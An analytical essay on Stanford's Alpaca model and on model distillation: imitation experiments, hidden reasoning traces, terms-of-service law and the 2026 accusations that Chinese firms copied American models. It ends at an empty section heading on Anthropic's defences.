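# Stanford Alpaca and how far closed model weights protect against imitation

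## How Stanford made, released and withdrew Alpaca

Alpaca is a language model that eight researchers at Stanford University released on 13 March 2023. It drew attention mainly because it cost less than $600 to make. The team started from LLaMA 7B, the smallest of a family of models that Meta had released the month before, and trained it on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with OpenAI's commercial model text-davinci-003. When the team's five students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, they preferred Alpaca's about half the time.

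OpenAI kept the weights of text-davinci-003 closed and sold access to the model through an API, which let customers send prompts and receive text. A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Alpaca led people to ask how much closed weights protect a model if a customer can buy enough of its text to train something similar. The answer depends a good deal on what the Stanford team bought and what it already had.

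What it already had was LLaMA. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, described four models of 7 to 65 billion weights, which they had trained entirely on public data, and reported that the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta gave the weights to researchers case by case, under a non-commercial licence, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). (Copies also leaked onto file-sharing networks in early March, so in practice the circle was wider.)

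LLaMA was awkward to use, though, because it was a base model, which Meta had trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. A base model can complete "The first man on the moon was", but it is much less reliable when asked for a poem about pandas. OpenAI had addressed this in its own models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It paid people to write and rank those examples. The programmer Simon Willison had been wondering what fine-tuning would cost an outsider. On the day of Alpaca's release, Willison (2023) reported in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that Stanford had fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 52,000 examples and $100 of computing, and that the model was small enough to run, slowly, on a phone.

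### The recipe

The method came from *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found a way to get a model to write most of the training examples, since people are slow and expensive at writing them. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a sample answer. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, usually six of their own and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had it continue the list. Further prompts separated the new instructions that were classification tasks from those that weren't, then produced inputs and answers for each. A filter removed any instruction worded too similarly to one already in the pool.

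This gave them 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. One author checked a sample of 200 and found only 54% valid in every part. Even so, when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this material, its score on a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with the 40.8 of an early OpenAI model that had learned from human-written examples. GPT-3 had learned from its own text, without help from a stronger model. This kind of fine-tuning therefore works at least partly by bringing out abilities the base model already has, so some of what Alpaca could do may not have come from its teacher.

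Wang and colleagues also tried a variant with a stronger teacher. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those, and the result did 10% better in their human evaluation. The Stanford team went further along the same road. The project's README file, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, lists the changes:

- text-davinci-003 wrote everything, instructions as well as answers.
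- A new prompt spelled out what a good set of tasks should look like and asked for 20 at once, which cut the cost considerably.
- The team dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks.
- Each instruction got one worked example, where Self-Instruct had often made two or three.

Willison published the new prompt in full. It required varied verbs and kinds of task, instructions of one or two sentences, and answers of less than 100 words. Three of the 175 human-written tasks, picked at random, followed as a pattern to continue. In one, the instruction is to write a haiku using a given word, the input is "summer", and the output is "The chill, worming in / Shock, pleasure, bursting within / Summer tongue awakes". Every entry in the finished dataset has the same three fields, but only about 40% have text in the input field.

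Finally, the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the 52,000 entries. The model received each instruction and predicted the answer piece by piece, and the training software adjusted the weights to make the words text-davinci-003 had written more probable. The team went through the dataset three times in batches of 128 entries, making about 1,200 adjustments in all.

Researchers call this distillation, with text-davinci-003 as the teacher and Alpaca as the student. The word originally had a stricter meaning, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, as Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one. If a teacher gives one city a 70% chance of being the right answer and another 25%, the student can learn only the first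 city's name from the text, but the probabilities also show that the second was a serious candidate.

Training on another model's probabilities can work much better than training without them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a speech-recognition model on 3% of their data, and it reached 44.5% accuracy on the test set. With the same 3% and the probabilities from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% that the full dataset gave. Alpaca's training data contained only text, so the team had less information to train on than probabilities would have given them. Any paying customer of an API also gets only text.

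### The cost

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues report in *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model, that the data cost less than $500, or just under one cent for each instruction and answer. The fine-tuning cost less than $100 and took three hours on eight A100s, the standard data-centre chip of the time. That is 24 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), at a cost of at most about $4 each.

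These two items make up the famous $600. The figure leaves out the time eight people spent on the project, which took just under two months, and the cost of running the public demo, which later became important. Above all, it leaves out the cost of developing the two models the team started from.

Touvron and colleagues reported that training LLaMA 7B took 82,432 GPU-hours, about 3,400 times as many as fine-tuning Alpaca took on the same type of chip. At $4 an hour, that would have cost around $330,000. This figure covers only the final training run. Meta's researchers estimated that developing the whole LLaMA family occupied 2,048 chips for about five months.

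OpenAI has not published what text-davinci-003 cost to develop. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (2023) repeats an estimate of $4.6 million for training its predecessor, GPT-3, which can serve as a rough substitute. The full cost of text-davinci-003 would also include everything OpenAI did to the model after that training.

The $600 was the price of the last step, for a team that could get a good base model for free and pay by the word for a good teacher model's output. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the three faculty members on the project, seems to have held a similar view. "I think much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA," he told The Stanford Daily, calling the base model "still a key bottleneck".

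### The evaluation

The claim that Alpaca resembled its teacher, text-davinci-003, rested on one small test. The five student authors took prompts from the test set that Wang and colleagues had written for Self-Instruct, which covers areas such as emails, social media posts and office tasks. In blind comparisons of the two models' answers, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

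That is a win rate of 50.3% over 179 comparisons. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way (1.96 times the square root of 0.25/179), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 58%. The test rules out a large gap between the models on prompts of this sort, but not a moderate one. The full test set has 252 instructions, and Taori and colleagues did not account for the other 73, which may have been ties or prompts that they left out.

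I would worry less about the sample size than about what the judges were looking at.

Each prompt was a single request with a single reply, so the test could not show how well either model handled a longer conversation. Most prompts were everyday writing tasks, where fluent answers look good and a judge who does not check facts will accept errors stated confidently. The judges had also built one of the two models. Blinding helps reduce bias toward their own model, but five people from one laboratory are still a narrow panel.

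Earlier test scores already gave some reason to expect that Alpaca would know less than its teacher. Touvron and colleagues had measured LLaMA 7B at 35.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and quoted 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the same generation as Alpaca's teacher. Training on 52,000 short answers was unlikely to close a gap that large, and asking the models to write emails would hardly reveal it.

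The team was fairly open about the weaknesses it found. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Another published example showed it writing well-phrased misinformation. Taori and colleagues added that hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, seemed common in Alpaca "even compared to text-davinci-003", a difference the 90-to-89 result had not shown. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were short, like those of its teacher, whose style it had clearly picked up.

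Taori and colleagues made their claims about Alpaca more cautious over time. In the first version of their post, which survives in a mirror of the website's code, they called Alpaca "open-source" and wrote that it "behaves similarly" to text-davinci-003. In the later version, they used "replicable" in the title, restricted the claim of similarity to a preliminary evaluation of single-turn prompts, and acknowledged that this evaluation may be limited in scale and diversity.

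### Release and withdrawal

On 13 March the team published the dataset, the code that generated it, the fine-tuning settings and a public demo. It held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, and promised to release the training code later. It restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models.

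The demo had two safeguards. A filter using OpenAI's moderation service blocked harmful content, and a watermark left a statistical trace in the text so that others could detect, with some probability, that Alpaca had produced it. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could get around both once they had the weights or trained their own model.

About a day after Alpaca's release, the code for *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023), dated 14 March, reproduced the recipe in under five hours on a single consumer graphics card. It trained a small set of additional weights and left LLaMA's own unchanged. Its developer published the additional weights too. Two days later Willison (2023), in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*, linked to instructions from the company Replicate, which had trained its own copy on rented chips. Like Alpaca-LoRA, that copy did not need Stanford's servers.

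Stanford shut the demo down on 21 March, eight days after the launch. The team said the demo had mostly achieved its purpose of making the research accessible, and gave "the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters" as its reasons for ending it.

Several outlets' headlines blamed hallucination for the withdrawal. AI Business' *That Was Fast* said Stanford pulled the demo "for Hallucinating", while Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* and TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* listed it first among the reasons. All three articles quote the statement, which does not mention hallucination. A content filter of this kind screens for harmful material and would not have caught Alpaca's wrong answer about the capital of Tanzania. The team had also described the hallucinations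 on launch day and opened the demo anyway. Hallucinations may still have played some part in the decision, but Gizmodo conceded that there was no word on what exactly had gone wrong. *Stanford Alpaca* (2023), a report on the news site Voicebot, stayed closer to the stated reasons and noted that Alpaca was apparently costly to host even though it had been cheap to build.

Stanford took down only the demo and left the dataset and code on GitHub, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could still repeat the fine-tuning for less than $100.

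A month later, the team released the weights indirectly, as a weight difference, which is a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and those of LLaMA 7B. The file is useless on its own, but Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page explains how to combine it with Meta's weights to recover the complete model. This let Stanford share its own contribution without distributing Meta's weights. The commit history of Hugging Face's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) dates the repository to 13 April 2023 and the first instructions to 16 April. The European Open Source AI Index still lists Alpaca's weights as public only through this difference.

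The code repository remains online but has not changed since July 2024. In late May 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing showed nearly 4,000 forks, or copies that other GitHub users had made.

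## What experiments show a student learns from its teacher

The day after Stanford released Alpaca, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that any company allowing wide access to a closed model, even through a paid API, was giving away its "business crown jewels", because competitors could nearly clone the model without building up their own fine-tuning data. He expected the profitable AI companies to be those that hid inputs and outputs from customers, could sue their imitators, or had some advantage other than the model's abilities.

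When commenters replied that distillation was nothing new, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim considerably. He wrote that a base model is hugely expensive to train, but the training is straightforward and the data mostly public. Fine-tuning needs little computing, but it relies on private examples that are expensive to produce, and companies had been counting on those examples for part of their protection. He thought Alpaca showed that a rival could cheaply copy the fine-tuning if it had "a new base comparable to the earlier base model".

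In May 2023 Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad published a leaked memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", in which a Google researcher argued that open models were catching up too fast for either company to keep a lasting advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) cited the memo in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* as an example of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage, and set out to test that belief.

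### Students of ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a series of students to imitate ChatGPT, varying the size of the base model and using from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of training text. The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and two versions of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The researchers did not need to buy anything from OpenAI, since they collected about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers.

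About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. Like Alpaca's 90-to-89 result, this looked close to parity. But the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

The students no longer matched ChatGPT on benchmarks with checkable answers. The team tested them on general knowledge, programming, school mathematics and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. Training on the broad mix of conversations did not raise the students' scores above those of plain LLaMA, and adding more conversations did not help. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), the conference version, reports that on Natural Questions LLaMA 13B fell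 from 20 to 15 after the training and LLaMA 7B fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The students had learned mostly style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. In one published example, a student answers a technical question with the same structure of overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT, but gets the substance completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors.

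Imitating a single skill worked much better. The team collected 6,000 question-and-answer pairs by repeatedly showing ChatGPT five examples, drawn at random from a seed set of ten, and asking for similar but distinct ones. Training on these pairs raised LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 17 to 22.

The form of the answers may explain some of this contrast. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a student trained to chat can lose marks even when its answer contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training data clashed with benchmarks of this kind. The student trained on 6,000 short answers may also have gained partly by learning to be brief. Broad training helped with summarising news articles, where style counts for more. The 7-billion model's score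 rose from 22.1 to 28.7, close to the 29.2 it reached with 200,000 summaries made for the purpose.

A larger base model, by contrast, steadily raised the students' scores, both on the benchmarks and with the human raters. Gudibande and colleagues argue that this is because a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in its original training, which uses perhaps a thousand times as much text as fine-tuning, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, a 2024 machine-learning conference paper on fine-tuning more generally, similarly reports that answers drawn only from a model's original training consistently beat those of models that had learned new knowledge from open fine-tuning datasets.

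The students also learned to decline prompts the way ChatGPT does. As their training data grew, this made them less toxic on a benchmark of prompts likely to provoke offensive text. OpenAI had worked carefully on that behaviour, and the students picked it up along with the lists and the confident tone.

The researchers softened their conclusion between the two versions. In May 2023 they called imitation "a false promise" and wrote that only an "unwieldy" amount of data or a better base model could close the gap. The conference version kept the phrase in its title, but its abstract says that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, though it falls short in many other ways. It also says that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the behaviour of the other's model. Yudkowsky had said nearly the same thing in his clarification.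 LLaMA 13B was far weaker than ChatGPT, so the experiment mostly tested the case he had excluded. It therefore hardly counts against his narrower claim, though it is strong evidence against the memo's broader one.

### Students of reasoning models

All these students learned from finished answers. From late 2024, companies offered reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. This working, called the reasoning trace, includes false starts and checks as well as the steps that lead to the solution, so it gives a student far more to imitate.

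Companies train such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It gave a base model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without showing the model any examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8% after further stages of training.

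DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher to fine-tune smaller open models, several of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on about 800,000 examples. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists the Qwen students' scores by size. For a baseline, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the ordinary chat version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was not trained on R1's output.

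| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics, easier) | GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| R1 student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| R1 student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1 student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1 student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

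These results are very different from those of 2023. On AIME, the largest of these students closed 86% of the gap between the Qwen baseline and R1, which has about 20 times as many weights. On the science questions it closed only 58%. The split is clearer in the 7-billion student, which scored twice as high as the untaught 32-billion model on AIME but no higher on science. A student can apparently learn from examples how to work through problems, while its knowledge of chemistry or physics still depends heavily on the size and quality of the base model. That part of the 2023 finding also holds for newer models and harder tests. It is less safe to assume that students would nearly match their teacher in subjects other than competition mathematics.

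The students in the table learned from full reasoning traces and also started from much better base models than LLaMA, so the table cannot separate the effects of these two changes since 2023. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it reached 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the R1 student of the same size. The base model could therefore gain a fair share of the ability without a teacher, but learning from the teacher's traces improved it considerably more. DeepSeek concluded that distillation gives small models better results for much less computing, but that moving beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

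The size of that advantage varies between companies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's results with those of the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's student averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, while its model trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. The corresponding scores for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models were 60.71 and 58.91, a difference of less than two points. Both companies also owned their teacher models and could use the complete traces, which an outsider copying a closed model may not be able to do.

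Google's API briefly returned the reasoning trace of its reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, along with the answer. Muennighoff and colleagues, including Tatsunori Hashimoto, who had also worked on Alpaca, sent the model 59,029 questions during that time. They discarded badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 examples across many subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours.

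The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% without further training when the software added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop reasoning, which often led the model to go back and correct a mistake. Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem test.

Only 53.6% of the solutions in the training set were correct. The training worked anyway, which suggests that the student was learning how to approach a problem and already knew most of the mathematics. Choosing 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the team's selected 1,000. That figure somewhat understates what a copier needs, because the team had to obtain all 59,000 traces before it could choose.

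### Full traces and summaries

Google later stopped showing Gemini's full traces, and other companies also hide or summarise theirs. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's test of how much this hinders copying. According to the Chinese journalist 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on full traces from the model Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%, or 43 fewer problems.

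That gap is too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to say how much either student learned from Claude, because 许's report doesn't name the student model or give its score before training. If the model started at 70%, it learned almost nothing from the summaries. If it started at 40%, it gained most of what it did from the full traces, and hiding the traces would give rather little protection.

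The benchmark is also weak by now. OpenAI explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that some of its tests are faulty and that its problems have leaked into models' training data. Leaked problems would probably inflate both students' scores, so they cast more doubt on the 80.4% as a measure of skill than on the difference between the two scores.

OpenAI has since found a difference in the same direction. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, it trained students on coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a little reinforcement learning, and those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries. Two companies have now seen the effect in programming, though both sell the models that hiding traces is supposed to protect. The advantage may not last through longer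 training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that data easily available from current APIs could improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces.

### How much a copier gains

For a company trying to keep up with the leaders, the useful measure is how much computing it saves by learning from their models. In April 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated a several-fold saving but called the evidence patchy. Results from the R1 students alone suggest a saving of several times when measured by the science questions and hundreds of times when measured by MATH, so it is unwise to trust a single benchmark.

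Epoch AI therefore looked for broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual recall, as expected from the 2023 experiments.

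A several-fold saving is valuable, but some copiers have a larger gap to close. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap without closing it, except perhaps for a company that cares about only a few narrow skills.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, is more doubtful about how much copying matters at the frontier. He describes the benefits as very uneven in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February 2026. A company with no training set-up of its own for a skill can improve a lot by copying the leader in that skill. But researchers have also seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, so a company still has most of the work to do after buying the text.

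Lambert's main objection concerns reinforcement learning, which the best models now need on a large scale. With this method, a model learns from which of its own attempts succeed. Another model's transcript can show what a good attempt looks like, but not where the student goes wrong. So a student trained on another model's text must still generate its own attempts, and Lambert points out that this makes up most of the computing cost.

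This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the R1 and s1 results. Those students came close to their teachers by fine-tuning alone, but on problems with short answers that are easy to check. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning alone would bring a student level with its teacher on long tasks, where a model has to use tools and recover from its own errors over many steps. DeepSeek's first experiment also shows that a company with a strong base model can develop reasoning without any examples from a teacher, so copied traces mainly give such a company a faster start.

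An imitator that trains its student with reinforcement learning still has one reason to pay for a closed model, which is to grade the student's answers. A program can check a sum, but a person or a model has to judge an essay or a research plan, and a strong closed model can do that for the price of its API. Gudibande and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility, which their experiments did not cover. By February 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way.

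## Terms of service, large-scale copying and the companies' defences

When Stanford released Alpaca, OpenAI's terms already barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar bans. A legal article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), noted that developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or a court order. It suggested that they had good reason to hold back, since the terms might not stand up in court.

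### Whom the terms bind

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The Stanford team had an account with OpenAI, but anyone could download Alpaca's 52,000 examples from GitHub without one. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant distinguishes banned users from customers with valid accounts who sell or share their conversations. Those customers may be breaking their contract, but a developer who buys the conversations and trains on them did not agree to it.

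Even when a company sues its own customer, it has to show that particular outputs were used to train a particular competing model, and a finished model doesn't include a list of its training data. If the customer is in another country, the company may also struggle to collect any damages it wins.

Copyright would solve part of this problem because it also binds people who never agreed to the terms. But *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that US law does not accept an AI system as an author and protects its output only where a person has contributed enough. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes a similar view of outputs and weights. It adds that federal copyright law may override contract claims that try to create the same kind of right, and that clauses against competition are probably legally weaker than clauses against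 harmful use.

Sokhansanj also doubts that trade-secret law would help, since a company can hardly call something secret if it sends it to every paying customer. He accepted that the argument would be different if copiers could obtain full hidden reasoning traces, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later Anthropic accused several companies of obtaining such traces, so the trade-secret argument now looks stronger than he judged it.

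He sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States made clear that breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act. Someone who returns under a false identity after a company has cut them off faces more legal risk. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get records from a public state website.

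No court appears to have ruled on training a language model on the outputs of another company's model. The closest AI case Sokhansanj mentions involved trade secrets and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The parties settled before the court reached the merits. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects that American academics and open-model developers worried a good deal about these terms of service in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded during 2024, and as of February 2026 he knew of no action against any smaller developer.

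### The campaigns of 2026

Since then, the companies have complained about copying on a much larger scale. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms.

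The numbers were much higher by September, when Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described campaigns by more companies.

| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
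| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total given |

The periods differ too much for the rows to serve as a ranking. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also changed quickly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in a June letter that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September figures work out to 1.6 million a day. Either the campaign sped up sharply or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

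Much of this traffic went through resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to people in China. Uren says their customers include professors, students and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70 to 90% less than the official price. The resellers can afford these discounts partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts and MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company.

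According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek instead quietly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and presented Claude's answers to its customers as those of its own model, Kimi. Such requests must be hard to tell from ordinary use, because real people wrote them for their own purposes. The forwarded requests also contained private material, including live passwords for a Russian government database.

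Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence. In February it cited matching network addresses, shared payment methods and account details that led to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

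This evidence about who was using Claude is fairly detailed, but outsiders cannot check the logs behind it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter. It has long argued for restricting chip exports to China, and it cites these campaigns as further support for that policy.

The accused companies have offered little in reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June either. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said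 the whole industry uses distillation.

Distillation is indeed common, and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But this is no defence against the charge of using false accounts.

### The agencies' advisory

Also in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies copying American models. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models. The $600 figure for Alpaca is incomplete in a similar way.

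The dates in the advisory need care. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

- all four Claude models, the earliest of which, Claude 3.7, appeared in February 2025
- both Gemini 2.5 models
- Grok 4
- GPT-5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in late September 2025, after the "late 2024 to mid-2025" period in which the agencies say the copying took place.

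The most likely explanation is that the agencies were including later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. If so, the list may accurately record what DeepSeek used that year, but most of the models on it came out too late to have contributed to the original R1, which persuaded many people that China was catching up. GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed early enough. So did o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the agencies don't list it for DeepSeek, although Lambert recalls that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking o1's hidden reasoning traces around the time of R1's release.

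The list for Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have trained on its output without a false account or a reseller.

### How much the copying helped

The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. I don't think scale can support that conclusion. It shows that the companies found Claude worth a lot of effort, but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

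From the February figures, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, contained 20 billion. He thought the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

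Lambert calls quantity a crude measure, and it can mislead in both directions. A small collection can matter if the copier chooses it well. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are nearly three times the number of examples used to train Alpaca, and in the s1 experiment 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces were enough to raise a student model's mathematics score sharply.

Large totals include a lot of traffic that never became training text. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with engineering work, and some of Moonshot's traffic served its customers.

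Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges of the three companies accused in February, although its models are among China's strongest. This was a reasonable argument against a simple link between copying and quality, but the September count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks has weakened it. Anthropic's counts also cover only Claude, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more heavily.

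A narrowing gap between American and Chinese models would not settle the question either. Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was far from the only factor. DeepSeek's experiments with reinforcement learning, for example, produced progress that did not need an American teacher model. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Lambert believes Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

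For comparison, Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This suggests that at least one well-informed person expected copying to save time, but it doesn't show how much time ByteDance lost.

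In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that models copied in this way fall short of the originals. This fits most of the experiments, but the original's performance is not a fixed limit. Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic distilling Sonnet from Opus. Anthropic had full access to the teacher model, which an outsider lacks, but the example shows that a student model can outperform its teacher when its developer also has good data and works fast.

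The most direct test of how much the copied data helped would be to train the same model with and without it. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a substantial benefit plausible, but only the companies accused of copying know what the data did for their models. Sokhansanj proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study the question before Congress passes stronger laws.

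### Anthropic's defences

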